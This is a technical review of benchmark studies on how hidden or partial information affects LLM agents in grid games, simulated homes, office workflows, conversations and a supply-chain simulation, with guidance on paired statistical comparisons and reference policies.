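*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* uses a grid game with many more difficulties. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, and it also sees a 5-by-5 area. Some squares stay unidentified until the agent spends energy measuring them, and some special tiles have effects that the game doesn't explain. Hazards spread, moves sometimes fail, parts of the view are wrong, and the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps. With all of this switched on, the models won these shares of 50 games on each size of grid:

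| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The limited view does not explain these low scores, because no model won more than half its games even on the smallest grid, where little is hidden. That grid is 6 by 6, but the outer squares are always walls, so only 16 squares are inside. From any of the middle four, the agent can see all 16.

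The researchers then switched off the added difficulties and varied them one at a time, which is the right way to find causes. Some results were surprising. GPT-5.2 won almost all its games when the game moved it every ten steps, possibly because the moves helped it explore. GPT-5 mini did badly when a few squares were unidentified but much better when many were. The researchers suggest that the model started measuring squares systematically only when there were enough of them to notice, and it did measure more.

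Another possible explanation for the GPT-5 mini result is that adding unidentified squares gives the agent more chances to find a key fragment, as well as hiding information. An unidentified square can turn into a key fragment when the agent measures it. The game's default settings place only two fragments on the grid, but the agent needs three, so it has to get the last one from a special tile or an unidentified square. A cleaner test would fix the contents of each square in advance, then show them in one condition and hide them in the other. The researchers didn't vary the size of the view, so the effect of the limited view is still unknown.

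### Counting the tasks solved in only one condition

Because both conditions use the same tasks, an evaluator can compare the results task by task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with an object's location revealed and the same 100 with it hidden:

| | Solved when hidden | Failed when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved when revealed** | 55 | 20 |
| **Failed when revealed** | 5 | 20 |

The agent solves 75 tasks with the information and 60 without it, so the observability gap is 15 percentage points. Evidence about how the information affects success comes only from the 25 tasks the agent solved in one condition but not the other, since it solved 55 in both conditions and failed 20 in both.

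If the information made no difference, the agent would be equally likely to solve each of these 25 tasks only with it or only without it. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

The same counts show how precise the gap is. Let $n$ be the number of tasks, $r$ the number solved only when the information is revealed, and $h$ the number solved only when it is hidden. Then:

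$$\text{gap} = \frac{r-h}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{r+h-\frac{(r-h)^2}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is 4.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24 points. Treating the results as two separate sets of 100 tasks, instead of pairing them, would widen the interval to about 2 to 28 points.

The two success rates alone aren't enough for this calculation, so evaluators should publish all four counts. An agent could also score 75% and 60% by solving 35 tasks in both conditions, 40 only with the information and 25 only without it. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

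On the five tasks that the agent solved only without the information, the longer prompt may have distracted it, or the results may vary from run to run. Running one of the conditions twice helps to tell which. If two runs with identical prompts disagree on ten tasks, five in each direction, then these five tasks are no reason to think that the information did harm.

Researchers often average step counts over successful attempts only, as both of the grid studies above did, and this can distort the comparison. Suppose the 55 tasks solved in both conditions take 10 steps each with the information and 16 without it. The 20 tasks solved only with the information are harder and take 25 steps each, and the five solved only without it take 16. The average over all successes is then 14 steps with the information and 16 without it, so the information appears to save only two steps per task, although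 it saved six on the tasks the agent solved both ways.

Repeated attempts at one task don't count as separate tasks. Sandfuchs and colleagues ran 13 attempts at each of three layouts, so the 39 attempts cover only three tasks. GPT-5-mini succeeded every time in two layouts and never in the third, so its results are a poor guide to how it would do in a fourth. The evaluator should calculate a success rate for each task in each condition and then compare those rates across tasks.

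Even a large effect can go undetected when there are few tasks. When the grid-game researchers varied one difficulty at a time, they ran five games at each setting, so a single win changed the score by 20 points. An agent that would win 60% of games in the long run has about an 8% chance of winning all five and a 9% chance of winning one or none. Even if an agent lost five games at one setting and won the same five at another, McNemar's test would give about a 6% probability of a result that one-sided if the setting made no difference. At least six tasks have to change, all in the same direction, before that probability falls below the usual threshold of 5%.

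## What such tests have found in homes, offices and conversations

Few researchers have run a fully matched comparison. The closest examples come from simulated homes, office software and conversations. In the homes, hiding information mostly slowed the agents down. In the office software, it cut the number of tasks they completed without breaking a rule by more than half.

### Finding objects in a house

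*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) tests pairs of agents on household jobs, such as clearing all the dishes from the living room. One agent controls a simulated robot and the other a simulated person in the same house. Jobs have 4.7 requirements on average, and the pair must meet all of them to succeed.

The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, chooses commands such as exploring a room, going to a table or picking up a cup. The harness keeps a written map of the rooms, furniture and objects, and includes a short version in each prompt. With full observability, the map contains every object from the start, while with partial observability it starts with all the rooms and furniture but adds an object only after an agent has seen it. For this comparison, one copy of the model made the decisions for both the robot and the person.

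| | Object locations revealed | Object locations hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 74% | 74% |
| Requirements met | 88% | 85% |
| Simulation steps | 1,347 | 2,298 |
| Decisions by the model | 17.5 | 20.7 |

Hiding the locations increased the number of steps by 71% but the number of decisions by less than a fifth, probably because a single "explore" command sends an agent around the furniture in a whole room. The model could make up to 50 decisions per job, so it could usually make three more without reaching the limit. A limit this high can hide how much worse an agent performs when it can't see the full state of the world.

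Chang and colleagues give each success rate a margin of about one percentage point, so hiding the locations could have lowered success by two or three points without a clear difference in the measured rates. The share of requirements met fell from 88% to 85%, which suggests that hiding the locations hurt performance slightly.

The benchmark still gave the agents a lot of information when it hid the locations. The agents had the layout of the house, the software limited the model to valid commands for objects that were already known, and the map kept a correctly labelled record of everything the agents had seen. The result shows that this model could search a known building with good tools, which is easier than searching an unfamiliar one.

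The model also failed about a quarter of the jobs when it knew where everything was. Its typical mistakes were skipping part of a job, doing things in the wrong order and putting objects on the wrong furniture. A scripted planner that could read the scoring rules as well as the locations completed 84% of the jobs.

*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) later tested o3-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on the benchmark. The reasoning model, o3-mini, did best both with full observability and with partial observability, where the locations were hidden.

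### Adding realistic movement and perception

Chang and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic in two stages. Here each agent had its own copy of the model, and the object locations were hidden throughout.

| How the agents move and handle objects | Where the map gets its labels | Jobs completed | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect skills | The simulator | 73% | 3,295 |
| Learned skills | The simulator | 57% | 6,495 |
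| Learned skills | Camera images | 30% | 12,491 |

The drop from 73% to 57% mainly reflects problems with acting, since the learned skills sometimes failed to pick up an object. But they also sometimes explored only part of a room, which left the model with less information.

The drop from 57% to 30% reflects errors in perception. In the last row, a vision system called ConceptGraphs builds the map from colour and depth images. It sometimes labelled a shelf as a table or assigned a table to the wrong room, and the model had trouble correcting these errors. The agent has a reason to explore when an object is missing from the map, but no reason to check a shelf labelled "table", because it looks like any other entry. This may be why wrong labels lowered success, whereas missing locations had only slowed the agent down.

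Some of these failures may have happened because the agents ran out of steps. *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, a follow-up that kept PARTNR's standard settings, gives the limit as 20,000 steps per agent. The average was 12,491, so some runs probably came close to the limit.

Chang and colleagues contrast the models' 30% completion rate with people's 93%. But people steered the simulated figures with a keyboard and mouse and saw the scene directly, so they didn't depend on the learned skills or the vision system. The researchers had also removed any job that nobody completed in six attempts. The 63-point difference therefore reflects perception, motor control and the choice of jobs as well as planning.

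### A follow-up with newer models

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* appeared in October 2026 and used 1,000 PARTNR tasks. In the original partially observable version, the robot could also use what the simulated person saw. This follow-up removed that advantage, so each agent's map came only from its own view. Each agent had its own copy of the model, and the agents couldn't message each other.

The researchers tested four models but ran full observability on only two of them, both from the older Llama 3.1 family.

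| Model | Jobs completed, locations hidden | Jobs completed, locations revealed | Steps, locations hidden | Steps, locations revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 64.7% | 4,214 | 2,383 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | 76.0% | 76.9% | 3,056 | 1,742 |

Both models needed 43% fewer steps when they knew the locations. Much of the reduction came early. With the 70B model, the robot picked up its first object after 387 steps instead of 909.

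The gap in success was 3.8 points for the 8B model (95% confidence interval about −0.4 to 8.0) and 0.9 points for the 70B model (about −2.8 to 4.6), if the runs are treated as separate samples. A large gap is therefore unlikely for the 70B model, but the 8B model may have had a moderate one. Each setting had only one run.

Knowing every location only slightly reduced wasted effort, such as both agents working on the same part of a job. An agent can know where every plate is without knowing which one its partner is about to pick up. The wasted share of the 70B model's effort fell from 39.4% to 35.6%, and the 8B model's from 62.3% to 60.0%.

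The other tests covered all four models and revealed less information. When the two agents were in the same room, they could share what they knew about objects, see what the other was doing and looking at, or both. Each cell gives the share of jobs completed and the average number of steps.

| Model | No sharing | Shared object knowledge | View of partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9%, 4,214 | 54.3%, 4,914 | 58.8%, 4,022 | 62.3%, 3,781 |
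| Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | 76.0%, 3,056 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 77.5%, 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4%, 4,118 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 81.1%, 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3%, 3,857 | 82.2%, 2,951 | 83.6%, 3,112 | 82.4%, 2,794 |

For the three stronger models, sharing never changed success by more than 1.5 points. With Gemini and DeepSeek, it cut the number of steps by 19% to 29%. These two newer models show the same pattern as the original study, although nobody has tested them with every location revealed.

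The 8B model's success fell by 6.6 points when the agents shared only object knowledge. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is probably not chance. The shared facts didn't include their source, so a cup that the partner had moved would appear somewhere new without explanation. The researchers suggest that the small model couldn't connect such changes with its partner and so repeated work. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the model's recovery to 62.3% when it could also see what its partner was doing.

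Agents succeeded less often when told to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. Their success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons with partial observability, by as much as 7.1 points, and in all four with full observability. The agents may have left work undone because they predicted that their partner would do it. Even when the Llama models were told where everything was, they got the type of the partner's next action wrong more than half the time. The instruction also made the prompts longer, which may have lowered success further.

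All these tests used perfect movement and correct object labels, and another language model played the "person". They show how much it helps an agent to know where objects are and to know about its partner in a simulator, where nothing gets dropped or misidentified.

### An office with rules that run out of sight

In World of Workflows, Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 office tasks that averaged 13 actions. The instructions included constraints, such as not publishing an article that someone has flagged. The agents saw tool responses either alone or with the audit log of database changes.

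Adding numbers to the asset example shows how much an agent can miss. Suppose a user has level 3 security clearance and three assets that need only level 1. The agent has to assign the user two laptops, D and E, which both need level 3. One constraint forbids giving users assets above their clearance level. As before, one hidden rule lowers the clearance of a user with more than three assets, and the other then removes any asset above the new level.

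| What happens | Tool response | What the log adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assigns laptop D | Success | D belongs to the user |
| A hidden rule lowers the user's clearance | None | Clearance changes from 3 to 2 |
| A hidden rule removes D | None | D no longer belongs to the user |
| The agent assigns laptop E | Success | E belongs to the user |
| A hidden rule lowers the user's clearance again | None | Clearance changes from 2 to 1 |
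| A hidden rule removes E | None | E no longer belongs to the user |

Assigning E breaks the constraint because the user has only level 2 by then. The user ends up with neither laptop and two fewer levels of clearance, but the agent has read two success messages. An agent with the log could notice the problem before assigning E. The tools can also read records, so even without the log it could find the same facts by looking up the user's record between the two assignments.

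The log made a large difference to how often agents reached the goal without breaking a constraint:

| Model | Goal reached, tool responses only | Goal reached, with log | No constraint broken, tool responses only | No constraint broken, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

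The last two columns count only tasks in which the agent also reached the goal. With the log, Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 21 tasks instead of 19, but the number in which it did so without breaking a constraint rose more, from three to eight.

These percentages are imprecise because there are only 50 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 went from solving two tasks (4%, with a 95% interval of about 1–14%) to solving fifteen (30%, with an interval of about 19–44%). These intervals are too narrow, because the tasks are five variants of each of ten templates. All fifteen successes could come from just three templates.

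Gupta and colleagues don't report which tasks each agent solved in both conditions, but the totals limit how weak the evidence that the log helped can be. At worst, Sonnet 4.5 lost the two tasks it had solved without the log and gained fifteen others with it. If the tasks were independent, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. The same calculation gives 7% for GPT-5.1, 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Opus 4.5. Only Sonnet 4.5's improvement is convincing by itself, though all four models improved.

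Many agents still broke constraints when they had the log. Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 29 tasks and broke a constraint in 14 of them. Agents generally didn't try to undo a violation. Some tasks were impossible to complete within the constraints. The prompt asked agents to report these tasks, but no model correctly identified them.

The log lists changes to the database rather than its full contents, so it reveals only part of the state. One action can change hundreds of entries in background system tables, and the researchers removed these from the log because they were seldom relevant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a short list of relevant changes, which helps the agent decide what to look at. An agent given the entire database without the log might do much worse.

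The instructions may also have made violations more likely. Gupta and colleagues told the agents to follow the listed steps in order, even where a shortcut would produce the same result, because some constraints apply to the intermediate steps. An agent could have read this as a reason not to stop and check. Other failures had nothing to do with missing information. For example, the Claude models sometimes wrote commands that the software couldn't read.

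A real office agent will often have to work without such a log, because logging can be expensive and slow, and reading the log may require special permission. The log also made the prompts longer, which raised the average cost per task from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 for Sonnet 4.5.

### Reading the log and predicting it

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether models could interpret the log when they didn't have to act. They recorded 50 sequences of actions that broke constraints and asked models to name the constraint and the action that broke it. GPT-5.1 was right 42% of the time with the log and 4% without it. Sonnet 4.5 was right 24.2% of the time with the log and 4.0% without it.

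In this test, the models couldn't look anything up, so the low scores without the log show only that tool responses seldom contain the answer.

The models did much better on sequences with only one broken constraint. With the log, three of the four models scored 80% and the fourth 70%, compared with 10% to 20% without it. All of these figures are multiples of ten, so the set may have been as small as ten sequences. Sequences with several connected violations were about twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens. The models could read the log in simple cases but had trouble when it was long and one change led to another.

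A model that could predict the log wouldn't need to see it, so the researchers tested whether models could do this. They gave models a list of actions and asked them to write the log entries that would result. They then measured the overlap between the predicted and actual entries, with 100% for a perfect prediction. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%.

Under the strict scoring, an entry counted only if the table, the field and both the old and new values were exactly right. The researchers describe the models as blind to how the system works. A new employee couldn't guess a company's private rules either, but could open the user's record after assigning the laptop and see that the clearance had changed.

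### Conversations in which one model knows both sides

Conversations hide information too, because neither person can read the other's mind. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a simulation removes this limit, using 90 scenarios from Sotopia, a simulation in which characters with private goals talk to each other. In one kind of scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In another, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price.

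The researchers ran the scenarios in three ways. In the realistic version, two separate models each played one character and had access only to that character's goals and secrets. In the "mind reader" version, each of the two models also had access to the other character's goals and secrets. In the "script" version, one model had all of this information and wrote the whole conversation at once.

Each model produced 450 conversations in each version, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how well the characters achieved their goals.

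| Model | Separate models | Mind readers | One scriptwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Comparing the separate models with the mind readers comes closest to measuring the value of the information. Revealing the other character's goals and secrets raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.81 for Mixtral. Having one model write both parts added another 0.99 for GPT-3.5 but only 0.10 for Mixtral. About two-thirds of GPT-3.5's total gain therefore came from having one model write both parts, which lets it decide what both characters do without having to persuade anyone.

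The mind readers' results may also understate how much it helps to see the other character's goal. The prompt still told each model that only it could see its own character's goal, although the other model could see it too.

The scriptwriter's success often looked unrealistic. On average, it mentioned the mutual friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separate models. In one example, a character with several friends asks almost immediately, "do you know Jacob?", and Jacob is the mutual friend.

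When bargaining, the scriptwriter's characters reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate models. More deals aren't necessarily better, since a buyer should sometimes walk away. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and tested it in the realistic version. The trained model reached a deal 93% of the time, and its overall score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, but it hardly improved at finding mutual friends. The training had probably made it more agreeable. It couldn't copy the scriptwriter's quick guesses, because it wasn't shown who the other person's friends were.

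Many papers at the time didn't report which version they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation, to find out how it produced its conversations. They found that an early version of the simulation worked much like their scriptwriter.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and GPT-4 alone judged whether the characters achieved their goals. Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Minds*, revisited the comparison using GPT-4o and scenarios adapted from Sotopia. Their agents weren't given each other's goals, but did better than the full-information scriptwriter on some important measures of dialogue quality.

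The new agents had extra help, so this isn't a direct replication. Before each reply, they wrote down what the other person might believe, want, intend and feel. They then drafted several replies, which three GPT-4o evaluators scored for empathy, strategy and consistency. The result shows that a more elaborate agent can make up for some missing information, at least in how well it talks, but not that hiding information helps.

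### Groups that each know part of the answer

A newer kind of test splits the facts behind a decision among several agents. Suppose three agents are choosing between two job candidates. All three know candidate A's two strengths. Candidate B has three strengths, and each agent knows a different one. Each agent therefore prefers A, but if they shared what they knew, they would see that B has more strengths.

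Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts it for language models. It splits the facts among a group of agents and compares their decision after discussion with the decision of a single agent that has all the facts. The single agent can solve every task, so a wrong answer from the group suggests that the discussion failed.

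This comparison changes the number of agents as well as the information. A group might talk its way to a wrong answer even if every member had all the facts. Testing a fully informed group too would show how much of the difference came from splitting the facts.

*Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models repeat many of the mistakes that human groups make on these tasks. It cites a 2012 review of experiments in which people spent more time discussing facts that everyone knew than facts that only one person knew. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. A group of agents that does worse when the facts are split may therefore do no worse than a group of people. Comparing the two would require people to do the same tasks with the facts split the same way.

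### Missing information that an agent can notice

The household agents could identify what information they were missing. If the task is to bring a cup and the map shows no cup, the agent clearly needs to explore. Each search rules out more places, and picking up the cup confirms that the search has succeeded. Giving the agent more steps raises its chance of success until it has searched everywhere.

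The office agents had no such signal, because their tools reported "success" whether or not a hidden rule had just removed the laptop. An agent that stops when every tool has reported success would not benefit from being allowed more steps. The agents in World of Workflows used 11 to 13 actions on average, fewer than the reference solutions.

Such omissions add up quickly. Suppose three actions in a task have harmful side effects. After each one, an agent has an 80% chance of checking the affected record, and a check always reveals the problem. The agent catches all three problems in $0.8^3$, or 51%, of tasks. If it checks only 20% of the time, it catches all three in less than 1% of tasks. A larger budget wouldn't change either figure unless it made the agent check more often.

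The important difference between these cases is whether something prompts the agent to check for missing or wrong information, and this can vary within the same setting. When PARTNR's vision system labelled a shelf as a table, the household agents had no obvious reason to check. At the party, a character knows that the stranger has friends it hasn't heard about, so it can ask about them. In the hidden-profile tasks, each agent has enough facts to reach a plausible answer, and may not realise that the others know something important.

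Sometimes a later action reveals the problem. When Chen and Chen made some actions in ALFWorld fail, their best agent usually noticed the failure because its next action was impossible. A household agent with an out-of-date map discovers that its partner has moved a cup when it tries to pick it up. But in the laptop example, the next assignment succeeds, so the agent can finish without learning that anything went wrong.

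No study has tested this explanation directly, and the household and office experiments also used different models, tasks and scoring. A study could test it by giving office agents a short warning, such as "other records have changed", after each action that had side effects, without saying which records. The agents would know to look but would still have to find the changes. If they did almost as well as agents with the full log, their main problem was failing to notice that something had changed.

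## Telling missing information apart from poor use of it

Hiding an object's location makes the task harder for every agent, including a perfect one, so an observability gap doesn't by itself show that an agent is weak. In World of Workflows, the agents did worse without the log, but they could have looked up the changed records themselves. Some of their loss was therefore avoidable, though nobody has worked out how much.

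### The part of the gap that no agent could avoid

The unavoidable part of a gap is the score an ideal agent would get with full information minus the score it would get with partial information. The rest is the agent's own shortfall. With $A$ for the agent's scores and $I$ for the ideal agent's:

$$\text{own shortfall} = (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{partial}}) - (I_{\text{full}} - I_{\text{partial}})$$

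In the ten-container example with a budget of 20 steps, hiding the location lowers the success rate from 100% to 80% for the ordered search, which is the ideal agent here, and to 57% for the forgetful agent. Of the 43 percentage points the forgetful agent loses, a better memory would recover 23. The ideal agent also loses the other 20, which only more steps or a hint could recover.

The subtraction works well here because the forgetful agent never fails when it knows the location. Suppose another agent searches perfectly but drops the object in 30% of its runs, wherever the object was. It scores 70% with the location revealed and 56% with it hidden. Subtracting the ideal agent's 20-point gap from this agent's 14-point gap gives a shortfall of −6, as if the clumsy agent were better than ideal. A negative result like this means that another problem lowers the agent's score in both conditions.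 Dividing the hidden-location score by the revealed-location score gives a more sensible answer. The clumsy agent keeps 56/70, or 80%, of its score when the location is hidden, the same as the ideal agent, while the forgetful agent keeps 57%.

The same split works for a single decision. Suppose the agent that gave the egg a 0.6 probability of being in the fridge, 0.3 in a cabinet and 0.1 in a drawer has time to open only one of them. It opens the cabinet, so it has a 30% chance of success, 70 percentage points less than an agent that knew where the egg was. Of those, 40 are due to missing information, because even the best choice, the fridge, would succeed only 60% of the time. The other 30 are due to choosing the cabinet over the fridge.

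In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the loss from missing information the value of perfect state information, and the loss from using information poorly the belief-action gap. They tried to measure both in gpt-oss-20b as it fetched a key and opened a door in a small grid. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to read the model's belief about its position from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it chose. When the model reasoned before moving instead of moving at once, its average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Taken at face value, these results mean that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs but made those beliefs less certain.

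The prompt contained the whole grid, so the model wasn't missing any information. But these measurements are rough, because some of the uncertainty may come from the probe. On positions outside its training data, the probe's best guess was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two cases, so the figures may not be on the same scale. Three of the model's failures are easier to interpret, because each time it moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate query, that the way was blocked.

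### Fair and privileged references

The ideal score is easy to calculate for ten containers but usually impossible for a realistic task. Evaluators therefore compare an agent's score with that of a reference policy, a program that makes decisions in the same task. A reference policy is fair if it has only the information the agent has, and privileged if it has more.

The forgetful agent scores 43 points less than a privileged reference that goes straight to the object, and 23 points less than a fair reference that searches in order. The 43-point gap has two causes. The agent had no way to know where the object was, and it made the avoidable mistake of returning to containers it had already found empty. PARTNR's scripted planner is privileged too, because it could read the object locations and the scoring rules, so its 84% completion rate is a poor guide to what a good planner could do with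 the locations hidden.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the standard engineering terms "filtering" for estimating the state and "control" for choosing actions to reach a goal. An agent has to do both and can fail at either. When an agent estimates the state correctly but still chooses badly, researchers call the failure the knowing-doing gap. In one experiment with slot-machine-like choices, models gave correct reasoning for 87% of decisions but often still picked the option that had given the best rewards so far instead of the one their reasoning supported.

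Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, cite that experiment and point out that similar business simulations can't tell missing information apart from poor use of it. RetailBench, a simulated supermarket, compares agents with a reference that reads the simulator's hidden fields. AIM-Bench, a set of ordering tasks, compares them with the decisions that would have been best given the actual demand. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine, has only a human baseline.

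### A supply chain with six hidden problems

In STOCKTAKE, the agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Each week it reads a dashboard of stock levels, sales, freight prices, port waiting times, canal traffic, supplier ratings and quality reports. It then decides how much to order, from which supplier and by which route, and has to write down its reasons. Shipping a unit by sea normally costs $4 and takes three weeks, while flying one in costs $15 and takes a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so an agent that spots trouble early can deal with it cheaply.

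Six hidden processes drive the costs: demand, the main supplier's reliability, the freight market, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each switches between normal and troubled conditions with set probabilities. The dashboard shows only their symptoms, and some are misleading. The supplier's rating is one grade too high, and canal traffic falls by the same amount in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. The agent's orders don't affect these processes, so every agent given the same random seed faces the same troubles.

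The reference policy receives the same dashboard as the agent. For each hidden process, it keeps a probability for every possible condition and updates those probabilities each week using its observations, as in the belief calculation for the egg. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of orders and precautions in each, and chooses whichever is cheapest on average.

A much simpler rule marks the bottom of the scale. Every week it orders enough to bring the stock, including units already on the way, up to about 93 units, and it ignores the symptoms completely. The skill score places the agent between the two:

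$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here $C$ is the total cost over the 26 weeks. An agent that costs as much as the simple rule scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. On one seed, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, so its skill score was 0.26.

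Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 seeds each in July 2026. A smaller language model read the reasons the agents gave each week and recorded which of the six problems the agents described as active.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay before naming | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
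| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models named similar shares of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. Grok's costs were higher than the simple rule's on most seeds. DeepSeek beat the rule on slightly more than half of the seeds, but a few very expensive runs pulled its average below zero.

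### Doing too little and doing too much

On one seed, Claude Sonnet 5 identified in week 16 that the port was becoming congested and skipped that week's sea order. It placed more sea orders later. In week 22 it had no stock left but ordered nothing, on the grounds that 104 units were already on the way. Those units were held up by the congestion it had identified. It placed no sea orders in the next two weeks either, and it ended four weeks in a row out of stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared.

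DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more, although customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 units were already on the way. It kept paying to store the extra stock after the closure ended, and the run finished with a skill score of −1.45.

Other runs had similar problems. Claude did worse than the simple rule on nine seeds, and on each one its spending on air freight exceeded the entire difference in cost. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly paying too much to solve real problems. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. Freight prices spiked on many seeds, and on 87% of these it never fixed its price in advance, even though it mentioned the spikes when explaining its decisions.

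Long disruptions were the hardest to handle. On seeds where port congestion lasted for weeks and overlapped with a rise in demand, the agents ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the troubled weeks they had correctly diagnosed. Better decisions might not have prevented all of these shortages, because sea freight takes three weeks and a shortage may come from an order placed long before the agent could have known about the problem. The agents also tended to notice the worst weeks. Across all seeds, they ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the troubled weeks they diagnosed but only 11% to 19% of those they missed. Deb and Krishnan don't report how often the reference ran out in the same weeks, which would show how many of the shortages were unavoidable.

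An agent can keep its shelves full by overspending, so a low shortage rate doesn't necessarily mean it is doing well. Grok had the lowest shortage rate in diagnosed weeks but one of the worst skill scores.

### How far STOCKTAKE separates knowing from doing

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures lie mainly in control. The evidence is good but incomplete, partly because the share of problems named doesn't account for false alarms. An agent that listed all six problems every week would score 100%, with no delay. If Grok often reported trouble that wasn't there and paid to protect against it, its low skill would come partly from failing to estimate the state. The check on air orders makes this unlikely for Claude, but there is no similar check for Grok or DeepSeek.

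An agent can also name a problem without fully understanding it. It may know that the port is congested but not have a good idea of how long the congestion will last, and the right order depends on both.

The reference receives the same observations as the models but has one advantage, which Deb and Krishnan disclose. It uses the true probabilities of each problem starting, continuing and ending, and the true noise level of each symptom. The models got only verbal descriptions, for example that a canal disruption may clear within a couple of weeks or drag on for many. Some of the gap between GPT-5.4's 0.62 and the reference's 1 may therefore reflect missing information. Giving the models the same tables of probabilities would show how much.

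This advantage can't explain scores below 0, because the simple rule doesn't use those probabilities. The prompt gave the models the typical weekly demand and the shipping times, which is most of what they needed to follow a similar rule. The negative scores are therefore stronger evidence of poor control than the scores' distance from 1.

The reference is imperfect because it considers only a short list of actions, and 33 of 196 individual runs beat it. Each model also had only one run per seed, so scores on single seeds could easily change on a rerun.

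### Giving the agent a computed belief

Evaluators can also separate the two failures by adding a third condition to the matched comparison. Here, a program calculates the belief from the agent's own observations and gives it to the agent, while the true state stays hidden. If the agent does better than in the ordinary hidden condition, it had been failing to work out the belief for itself. Any further improvement when the true state is revealed comes from removing the remaining uncertainty.

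In the ten-container example, the belief would be a list of the containers the agent hasn't checked yet, all equally likely. With this list, the forgetful agent would stop rechecking containers, and its score would rise from 57% to 80%. Revealing the location would raise it to 100%. The third condition therefore gives the same split, 23 points lost to poor use of information and 20 to missing information, without an ideal agent for comparison.

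*Belief-State Engine* tested this approach with a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ points. After two sounds from the same side, the other door is safe with 97% probability and opening it has an expected value of about +6.7 points, so listening a second time is worthwhile.

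GPT-4o played 40 rounds in each of three conditions. When it saw only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately every time and chose the safe one in 32 rounds. The results were the same when it kept its own belief in words. When it received the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose the safe door in 38 rounds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes a strategy called certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the best estimate were true. Here that means treating 85% as certain and opening the door too soon, although the strategy works well for some engineering problems.

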